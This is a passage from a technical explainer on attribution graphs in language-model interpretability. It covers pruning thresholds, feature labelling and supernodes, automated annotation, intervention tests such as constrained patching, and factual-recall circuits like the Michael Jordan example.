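Scores from different prompts are hard to compare. Der and colleagues calculated both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that both rose with length. They don't know why, but mention as one possible reason that longer conversations spread the computation over more features. Their highest scores came from an autoencoder that reconstructed single-token activations slightly less accurately than the standard one, with an error of 0.167 compared with 0.162.

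Neither score depends on whether the features are interpretable. A path counts in full even if it runs through a feature with no recognisable meaning, or if attention heads carry a token's embedding straight to the logit.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune the full graph in two stages, first the nodes and then the edges.

They sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until their combined share of the total reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default. They then score each edge between the remaining nodes by multiplying its share in A by the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges that make up about 98 per cent of the total. The multiplication gives a low score to an edge that supplies a large share of an unimportant node's input. In the invented graph, "capital" supplies all the input to "say a capital", but that edge scores only 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3, while the edge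 from "Texas" to "Austin" scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

With a threshold of 0.7, the node rule makes the invented graph misleading. "Dallas" and "Texas" together have 1.1 of the total influence of 1.8, or 61 per cent. Adding "capital" would raise the share to 78 per cent, which is over the threshold, so the rule leaves it out. The remaining graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin and doesn't show why the answer is a capital, although "say a capital" supplied 30 per cent of the logit's input.

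The scores can reflect such losses if removed nodes count as errors. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues add each removed node's contributions to those of the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. This lowers the invented graph's replacement score from 0.9 to 0.6 and its completeness score from 0.94 to 0.73.

Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a real graph, in which the model completes an acronym:

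| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The table shows no natural place to stop, and the researchers call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They picked the defaults by hand to keep the important paths in a graph that a person could still read.

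A threshold of 0.8 also doesn't mean that the pruned graph explains 80 per cent of the prediction. The total counts every node along a path, which is why it came to 1.8 in the example. The acronym graph's completeness at the 0.8 threshold was 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues offer the percentage reading only as a very rough guide.

With the default settings, their graphs typically shrink by a factor of about 10 in nodes and 500 in edges. Der and colleagues used the same thresholds on a 14-turn conversation and got a smaller reduction, from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The pruned graph is still much too big to take in at once.

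A given threshold removes fewer nodes when influence is spread more evenly across the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image-generating diffusion model, shows this with 86 graphs. Graphs traced back from features in the model's text stream started smaller than those traced back from its image stream, but were larger after pruning, with a median of 493 nodes against 310. Influence in the text graphs was spread more evenly, so more nodes were needed to reach 80 per cent of it.

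Other researchers have changed the settings or the rule, so the number of nodes or arrows in a published graph means little without them:

- For graphs such as one of the prompt "The opposite of "large" is", *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps 80 per cent of the influence for features but 95 per cent for edges.
- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) sets the threshold for features at 0.95 by default, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700.
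- *SCAN* applies its threshold separately to the inputs of each target, so a minor node can keep its own main inputs. It then removes any node that no longer leads anywhere.

Pruning can also make up for a transcoder with too many active features. The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues reports that, for a pruned graph of a given sparsity, transcoders scored best when they began with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needed. Transcoders sparse enough to use without pruning scored worse, as did those that needed very heavy pruning.

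Researchers usually make a further selection by hand for the small diagrams in their papers. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score theirs, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. Neuronpedia does calculate both scores for hand-made subgraphs, counting only the features the user has included.

### What absolute values hide

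An edge with a negative weight suppresses its target. The influence calculation discards the signs of the edge weights, but the graph keeps them, so a reader who clicks on a node can see which inputs excite it and which suppress it.

Suppose the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the invented graph had a weight of −2 instead of 2. The edges into "Austin" would add up to 6 instead of 10. "Dallas" would raise the logit by 4 through "Texas" and lower it by 2 directly, for a net effect of 2. Its influence would still be 0.6, because influence measures how much a node is involved in producing the answer, whether it raises or lowers the logit. The replacement and completeness scores would not change either.

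Dividing by the total input also hides cancellation between inputs. A feature with inputs of +100 and −97 has a pre-activation of only 3, but in A the inputs have shares of 0.51 and 0.49, the same as they would have if both were positive.

Dropping the signs avoids a problem that arises when large positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Their signed total is then close to zero, and dividing by it would give enormous shares that outweigh the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. This avoids the same problem, but it gives every suppressive edge a score of zero, so those edges are among the first to be pruned. In the altered example, the influence of "Dallas" would be 0.5, all of it through "Texas".

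*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines influence as a signed contribution and takes its absolute value only when adding up the totals for pruning, so influence can be negative there but not in the original method.

A feature that stays off has no node, so the graph doesn't show features that were completely suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which features for well-known people and questions switch off. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off, but an ordinary graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair.

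Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand once they suspect that it matters. Finding it is harder, since a large transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues lists identifying important suppressive edges among the method's open problems.

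## Naming the features and grouping them

A pruned graph identifies its features only by number. To turn it into a diagram with boxes such as "Texas" and "say Austin", someone has to work out what each feature responds to, label it and decide which features belong together.

### Reading a feature

Ameisen and colleagues name a feature mainly by reading text snippets from public datasets that activate it. They read the snippets with the strongest activation and others spread between the maximum and zero, with the active tokens highlighted. They also look at which output tokens the feature most promotes or suppresses through the unembedding matrix, and at its neighbours in the graph.

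Input features are among the easiest to label. They are active on a particular word or a few closely related words, and most are in early layers. Output features, common in late layers, promote a particular next token, and researchers label them "say X". The two kinds can concern the same word but be active in different places. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give these examples from a Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B:

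| Label | Where it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (state) | Mentions of Texas, its cities and its counties | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" |
| say capital city | Words such as "in", "from" and "the" just before a place name | "Washington", "Beijing", "Canberra" |
| say "governor" | State names and mentions of state officials | "governor" |

Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, and labelling them may take all three kinds of evidence. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues describe the short labels in their own graphs as "very rough interpretations" that miss considerable detail.

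### From features to supernodes

A graph often contains several features that play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For the acronym, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore grouped them into one supernode, "Digital". On a prompt about capital letters, the same three features might need separate supernodes.

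There is no fixed rule for forming a supernode. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their edges. They generally want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vector and by position in the graph, but none of the methods produced all the groupings they needed.

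Some features belong in a supernode only for the prompt being studied. The "Michael Jordan" supernode, for example, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers kept it because its response to the name was what mattered on that prompt.

An arrow between two supernodes summarises many edges. For a target supernode T and a source supernode S, its weight is

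weight(S→T) = Σ f(n) · A(n, S) / Σ f(n)

where both sums run over the features n in T. A(n, S) is the normalised input that n receives from all of S, and f(n) is the share of n's input that comes from outside T. Suppose an invented "Texas" supernode has two features. The first gets half its input from the "Dallas" supernode and none from its partner. The second gets 0.2 from "Dallas" and 0.6 from its partner, so only 0.4 of its input is external. The arrow's weight is (1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.4), or about 0.41. A plain average would give 0.35, because it would count the second feature fully although that feature mostly repeats the first.

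With this much freedom, researchers could choose groups that fit a preferred explanation. Lindsey and colleagues guard against this by fixing their labels and groupings before they measure the effects of any intervention, but they still call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left readers to judge from the published graphs.

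### When the label is wrong

Addition is one of the few tasks where researchers can check a feature's label completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They then compared these records with the labels they had given the features after reading text snippets.

The researchers had mislabeled many features. One was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They had labeled it "the sum ends in 5" based on the text that followed in the snippets. Every sum there did end in 5, but a feature for the sum would also have to be active for 7 + 8. The feature detects the two final digits and feeds into the features that represent the sum, so the label placed it one step too late in the calculation.

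The researchers also had trouble telling apart features for rough sizes at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but this could have been because those inputs were common in the dataset. For most concepts, nobody can list every possible input, so similar mistakes would go unnoticed. They expect labelling to be much harder for the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusing a request.

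### One label, many features

A label can also suggest a single feature that the transcoder doesn't contain. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features in larger transcoders tended to be less general. A box labelled "say during" is therefore the analyst's grouping of several narrower features.

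This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several specific features where a person would expect a single general one. Each specific feature may have a sensible meaning, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next. In feature absorption, a related problem, a specific feature takes over cases that a general one would otherwise cover. This can leave odd gaps in the general feature, which might cover US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

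A smaller transcoder may split concepts less, but it also captures less of the model's computation. Researchers can group the split features into supernodes by hand, but this loses some detail. It also makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism for two prompts, because the "say during" supernode may contain different features in each graph. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is probably a transcoder with features at several levels of generality, and note that others have built sparse autoencoders like this.

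### Labelling with probe prompts

On the Dallas prompt, a feature that peaks on "is" could be detecting the word "is" or promoting whatever comes next. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) distinguish the two by measuring the feature's activation on other sentences, called probes. A language model writes four or five probes for each prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". One feature that peaked weakly on "is" in the Dallas prompt peaked on "is", "as" or "the" in the probes. Its strongest activation by far was on a "the" just before "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)".

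Fixed rules turn these measurements into labels:

- A feature that consistently peaks on one content word takes that word as its name.
- A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" becomes "Say X", where X is a content word within seven tokens.
- A feature that is active across much of each sentence gets a label such as "(capital) related".
- A feature that peaks on several related content words takes the name of the one with the strongest activation.

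Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can trace a label back to the rule that produced it, but the rules rely on a list of 87 English function words. They failed on a French version of the antonym prompt until the researchers added French words.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B with 44,596 interventions meant to swap one answer for another. To change Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for example, they suppressed features labelled for Indiana and amplified features labelled for Minnesota. A swap counted as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. One control used random features matched in number and layer, and another used the most influential features in the graph, matched in total influence.

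| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did much better than the random features, but these figures give the best result for each pair after trying seven combinations of groups and searching for a suitable strength. With all three groups (city, state and capital for the state question) at the standard strength, the success rate fell to about 31 per cent for states and 6 per cent for books. The random features were also tried several times, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

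Some failures showed that the features' labels were slightly wrong. Amplifying the features labelled for the company Oculus made the model name its product, the Rift, instead of its founder, Palmer Luckey. Features labelled "Kansas" made it name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, object to the usual practice of describing a feature by text snippets and promoted tokens. These describe what happens at the position where the feature is active, but its causes may lie much earlier in the text and its effects much later. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

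ADAG, released in April 2026, instead gives each unit an attribution profile with two parts. For a unit with activation m, these are

input attribution for token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to candidate token j = m · ∂logit_j/∂m

where x_i is the embedding of input token i. The first part measures how much each word of the prompt contributed to the unit's activity, and the second how much the unit raised or lowered each candidate answer. The method works with transcoder features too, but the experiments used the model's own neurons.

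To compare two units on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions, a, and of their output contributions, c. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c). Two units that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions might have a = 0.9 and c = 0. Their harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45 and might put them in the same group. ADAG averages each pair's scores over all prompts where both units appear, then clusters the units. The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand.

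With 64 clusters on a set of state-capital prompts, almost no two features in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. Three standard clustering methods produced such pairs 10 to 23 per cent of the time.

ADAG then labels the clusters with two language models. One writes a description, and the other uses only that description to predict the cluster's attribution scores. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is the description's grade. Arora and colleagues compared this system with an expert on eight supernodes that people had made for the Dallas prompt:

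| What the label describes | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input attributions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output contributions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model had an advantage because its grades are for the highest-graded of 20 descriptions. It still scored lower than the expert on the inputs to "say Austin", at 0.437 compared with the expert's 0.665.

The full system also found clusters that affected the answer. Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent, while switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Switching off most other clusters individually had little effect on the top answers. The "Dallas Texas" label also combines the city and the state, so a diagram that uses it can't show a step from one to the other. The hand-made version keeps them in separate supernodes.

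### Asking a language model to annotate the graph

In August 2026 Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach, asking a language model to group the features using their descriptions. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five text snippets and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

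They compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library, including the Michael Jordan and "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" prompts. GPT-5 mini also served as the judge. It was given a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and then the five text snippets out of ten that activated the group's features.

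| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct snippets | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The wrong options came from features that the annotator had left ungrouped. People grouped only 34 features per graph, so many of the features they left out probably fitted their groups too, which made those groups harder to identify. This may explain much of the 93.4 per cent score for the version that sorted every feature. It is less likely to explain the top-50 version's lead, because that version left even more features ungrouped than people did.

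For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the middle step, such as Texas. In two of the other three cases it missed the features for that step, and in the third the pruned graph had none. GPT-5 mini saw the prompt, so it could have guessed which state to expect, although it was told to name groups from the feature descriptions. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, which supports the grouping.

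Because annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for unusual graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had another model choose ten for review, and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the prompt didn't mention water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

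### What agreement with human labels shows

These results suggest that a program can do much of the sorting that now takes researchers hours, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are right. Patel and colleagues' scores measure how recognisable a group is, so two annotators could score equally well with groups that contain different features. A person and a language model reading the same snippets can also make the same mistake. For example, the snippets for the 6 + 9 feature would lead both towards "the sum ends in 5".

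Two different groupings can also pass the same intervention test. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's method put 458 features into eight supernodes, while a person had put about 21 into five. The researchers then used each grouping to try to make the model answer Austin when asked for the capitals of the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the human groups, none of the swaps worked. The labels therefore carried information, but the test couldn't show which grouping was closer to the model's computation.

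Addition is again the clearest check, because earlier research had already traced its main steps. Patel and colleagues ran their system on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 groups. Most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens", and only 12 had names that referred to any part of the arithmetic. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge still picked the correct feature 87 per cent of the time. Patel and colleagues concluded that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a group can be coherent without showing anything about how the model adds.

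## Testing a graph by changing the model's features

Even a well-labelled graph describes the local replacement model, which may reach the right answer by steps the original model doesn't take. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each part of a graph as a hypothesis, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely". To test it, they change feature A inside the original model and measure the effect on B and X.

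Such a test uses features from the transcoder, but researchers measure the effects of changing them in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this makes the test partly independent of the transcoder, because a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The degree of independence depends on how researchers change the features.

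### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a procedure they call constrained patching. For a feature with activation a and decoder vector d^ℓ for layer ℓ, it works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its feature activations and every MLP output y^ℓ.
2. Choose the features to change, usually a whole supernode, and a multiplier M for their activations. Setting M to 0 switches a feature off, and setting it to −1 reverses what it writes.
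3. Choose the last layer of the patch, L.
4. From the feature's own layer up to L, replace each MLP output with y^ℓ + (M − 1) · a · d^ℓ. If there are several features, add up their changes.
5. Hold those outputs fixed and let the MLP layers after L compute their own outputs from the altered residual stream. Keep the attention patterns at their recorded values throughout.
6. Compare the later features and the logits with those from the first run.

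A simpler method adds the change at each layer while the model runs normally, but with a cross-layer feature this can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 4 units to the output of layer 2 and 2 units to the output of layer 3, and that in the original model layer 3 produces its 2 units by reading and amplifying the 4. Subtracting 4 at layer 2 already makes layer 3 produce 2 units less. Subtracting another 2 at layer 3 brings the total change to 8, although the feature contributed only 6. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

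Constrained patching avoids this by fixing layer 3's output at its recorded value minus 2. But it prevents the layers inside the patch from responding to the change. If L were the model's last layer, every MLP output would be fixed in advance and the experiment would test nothing. If L is early, the patch omits anything the feature writes to later layers. Researchers therefore rarely measure a feature's whole effect in one experiment.

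Iterative patching does let features inside the range respond. After changing a feature in layer 1, the researcher recalculates the features in layer 2, uses their new values to recalculate those in layer 3, and so on up to layer L. The original model then continues from the resulting residual stream. The transcoder calculates the knock-on effects within the range, and its errors can build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the vectors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it changes less at once.

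### Which results could have come out otherwise

In an invented chain, feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit for token X. The edge from A to B has a weight of 4, and B's pre-activation is 5. If a researcher switches A off with a patch that runs up to B's layer, B's pre-activation falls to 1. This result is almost certain in the original model because switching A off removes its decoder vectors from the residual stream, and B's encoder measures exactly that change. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges.

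The effects on C and X are the real test of the graph because they depend on whether the model's own MLP layers respond to the change as the graph predicts.

The acronym prompt from the previous section, which the model completes with "DAG", gave both kinds of result. Suppressing the features for "Digital" weakened the features for saying a word's first letter, which are one step away. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", which is further along the path. Only the effects on "say DA_" provide much evidence for the graph.

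A graph also predicts which features an intervention should leave unchanged. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the path for the last digit but left the path for the approximate sum mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic.

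Interventions can also show that a plausible feature makes no difference to a particular answer. Purvi Goel and two colleagues describe such a case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). When a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass, two of its active features responded to similar text snippets and promoted similar tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was mainly connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

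They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, choosing each group so that only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. It scored 0.457 when given only text snippets, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Adding the tokens each feature promotes and its strongest later connections improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but even with all this information, the ranking was a poor substitute for testing the features.

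CLTs also make testing harder because a direct edge can skip a real step, as in the XOR network that Lange and colleagues built. A patch covering both layers of that network would change the answer exactly as the false graph predicts, since the patch itself writes the change. Ending the patch after the first layer would let the real second layer respond. Lange and colleagues exposed the missing step by cutting the connection between the layers, which stopped the network from working.

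### How hard to push, and in which layer

The most natural experiment is to switch a feature off and see what the model does without it, but this often barely changes the answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations before the prediction changed meaningfully. When they inserted features that were not active on a prompt, they often used activations far above those features' typical values.

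The strength needed also varies between supernodes. In the acronym graph, suppressing "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but suppressing it at −5 had a clear effect. "Say _A" contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and it influences the answer indirectly.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that large multipliers are necessary because the experiments capture each mechanism only partly, even when the graph is right about a feature's role. This is plausible because a constrained patch omits the feature's later writes, and other features may contribute to the same effect. But a transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so no prompt could set it to −1 times its normal value. A large multiplier may put the model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. If the answer changes only in such a state, the experiment shows that the feature's direction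 can affect the answer, but not that the model relied on the feature at its normal strength.

Comparing the result with the effect of an equally strong change to other features helps to rule out general disruption. Birardi and Paulo's random controls, for example, rarely produced the intended answer. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because if two mechanisms contribute to the same answer in parallel, the model may still give that answer after losing one of them.

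Researchers also choose L, the patch's end layer. For each supernode they suppressed in the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues tried several values of L and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's logit. The effect should depend on L because the "Analytics" features act on the answer mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 or later. A longer patch includes more of what the "Analytics" features write, so its effect should grow at first. Once the patch covers the later features' layers, it holds their outputs fixed, and the effect should shrink.

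The graph therefore predicts a curve with a plateau before layer 13 and a decline afterwards. Comparing the full measured curve with this prediction is a stricter test than reporting only its highest point. Picking the largest of many measurements also tends to exaggerate an effect, although it can't create one if the feature has no influence at any layer.

Earlier circuit research had similar problems. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments often differ and re-examines three published circuits, whose faithfulness scores depended heavily on such details.

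### Testing whole graphs

Case studies check a few chains that researchers found interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests on their 18-layer research model.

In the first test, the researchers switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence correlated with this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and its activation was the worst predictor. This supports using influence for pruning, though the researchers tried several layer ranges for the patches here too.

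The second test used pairs of features from 20 prompts. For each pair, the researchers switched off the earlier feature and measured the relative change in the later one. The Spearman correlation between this change and the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

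This result doesn't depend on choosing the best layer, because every patch ran from the feature's own layer to two layers later. But the test was lenient in two ways. Some pairs are direct neighbours, where agreement is nearly guaranteed. The comparison also used absolute values, so a feature that rose when the graph predicted a fall could still count as agreement.

In the third test, the researchers made the same small change to the local replacement model and the original model. They used three kinds of change: altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, and adding a random direction. Altering an earlier feature is probably closest to what happens on real text.

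One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the original model's change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means the error must be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The measured error is close to that minimum, so at this distance the replacement model's change is about the right size, and most of the error is in its direction.

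Further on, the direction gradually worsens and the size can become very wrong. The largest transcoders did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. PLTs began with a lower squared error than CLTs, but errors then built up somewhat faster in the largest PLTs.

Ameisen and colleagues note that this decay seems at odds with their successful case studies and suspect a combination of causes. The results differ partly because the case studies are much coarser tests. In them, the researchers usually change a whole supernode, check whether other supernodes and the answer go up or down, and use the layer with the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test even if the effect sizes it predicts are badly wrong.

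Normalisation may explain why the sizes are wrong while the directions remain related. The original model recalculates the number it divides by after every change, whereas the local replacement model keeps the recorded one. When a change lengthens the residual stream vector, the original model therefore divides by a larger number, but the replacement model does not.

The researchers conclude that their circuits may be "mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level". Their predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later, but much worse many layers later. By this standard, a graph is more reliable for showing which groups of features affect an answer, and in which direction, than for measuring the exact strength of a long chain.

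### Training for faithfulness

Transcoders may be unfaithful partly because their usual training doesn't reward faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues only checked for it afterwards.

In his 2025 work on a toy model, Olah gives a reason to still expect some faithfulness. A transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, which limits how far the two can diverge. Similarly, two sorting programs with identical memory contents after every step would probably be running the same algorithm. The XOR network is a counterexample to this reasoning for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

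Olah's transcoder for the absolute-value function failed differently, by learning a feature for one frequently repeated input. How strongly such features appeared depended on the amount of repetition times the strength of the sparsity penalty, so both were necessary for them to appear.

His remedy, a penalty on differences between the two Jacobians, would be very expensive if training had to calculate the full tables. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector v and penalises

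‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

Averaged over many random vectors, this is equivalent to comparing the full tables, up to a constant factor, and it takes little compute with backpropagation. A transcoder could still lower its loss in an unintended way by using barely active features with large weights, which would change the Jacobian a great deal while adding little to an L1 sparsity penalty. The tanh penalty discourages this because it comes closer to counting active features. Olah presents all of this as very preliminary.

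On real models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of the Jacobian agreement came from transcoder features that closely match single neurons. They also changed the training so that the other features became combinations of a few neurons, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. This ties more of the transcoder to the model's own neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses those combinations as units.

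Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid an imitation network altogether and divide up the model's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece reads from one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition. An extra term for each matrix makes up any difference between the sum of its pieces and the original weights.

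Training optimizes the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any given input, and so that removing the supposedly unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, preserves the model's output. Testing different combinations matters because the effects of two pieces can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that always removed them together would wrongly classify both as unused. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, which shows that the piece is used.

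There are far too many combinations of removals to try them all, so an earlier version of the method sampled them at random. VPD in effect makes a severe intervention test part of the training by searching for the removals that most damage the output and training the pieces to withstand them.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It balanced sparsity and accurate reconstruction better than PLTs and CLTs did, and its pieces were about as interpretable and less prone to splitting. It also decomposed the attention layers, where some pieces with a single role were spread over several heads. As a test, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the expected effect. The model is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku or even Gemma 2 2B, so it is not yet known whether the method works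 at their scale.

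## One-step recall: a person, a sport, a city

The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" needs only one stored fact, whereas the Dallas prompt needs two. The 18-layer research model completes it with "basketball" and gives that word a probability of 65 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues traced this prediction, they found two main paths in the graph:

- The tokens "plays" and "sport" activate features for sport in general, then "say a sport" features. These raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports.
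- The name activates features for discussions of basketball. These raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

The first path narrows the answer to a sport, and the second favours basketball. Suppose there are only three candidate words, and the first path adds 4 to the logits for "basketball" and "football", while the second adds 4 to "basketball" and "NBA" and subtracts 1 from "football". Either path alone would leave "basketball" tied with another word at about 50 per cent. Together they give "basketball" a logit of 8, "NBA" 4 and "football" 3, which softmax turns into a probability of about 98 per cent for "basketball".

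The supernodes for the name and for "sport" also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, through attention heads alone.

The graph is less clear about how the model puts the name together. The "Michael Jordan" supernode combines features that respond to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the full name, features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings.

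To test the two paths, the researchers suppressed each supernode in the original model. Suppressing either "sport" or "Michael Jordan" had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a smaller effect on the other supernode. This supports parallel paths, because in a single chain, suppressing the earlier supernode should have weakened the later one too. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball also had a large effect on the logit. Because the experiment kept attention patterns fixed, it could not detect whether the word "sport" affects how strongly the last token attends to "Jordan", which an earlier theory of recall treats as a central step.

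### Earlier accounts of factual recall

That theory comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They described recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the last token of the subject's name with many facts about the subject. In GPT-2, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" comes to promote "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".
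2. Attention carries the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. The last token uses the relation to query the enriched name, and attention heads extract the one fact that the prompt asks for.

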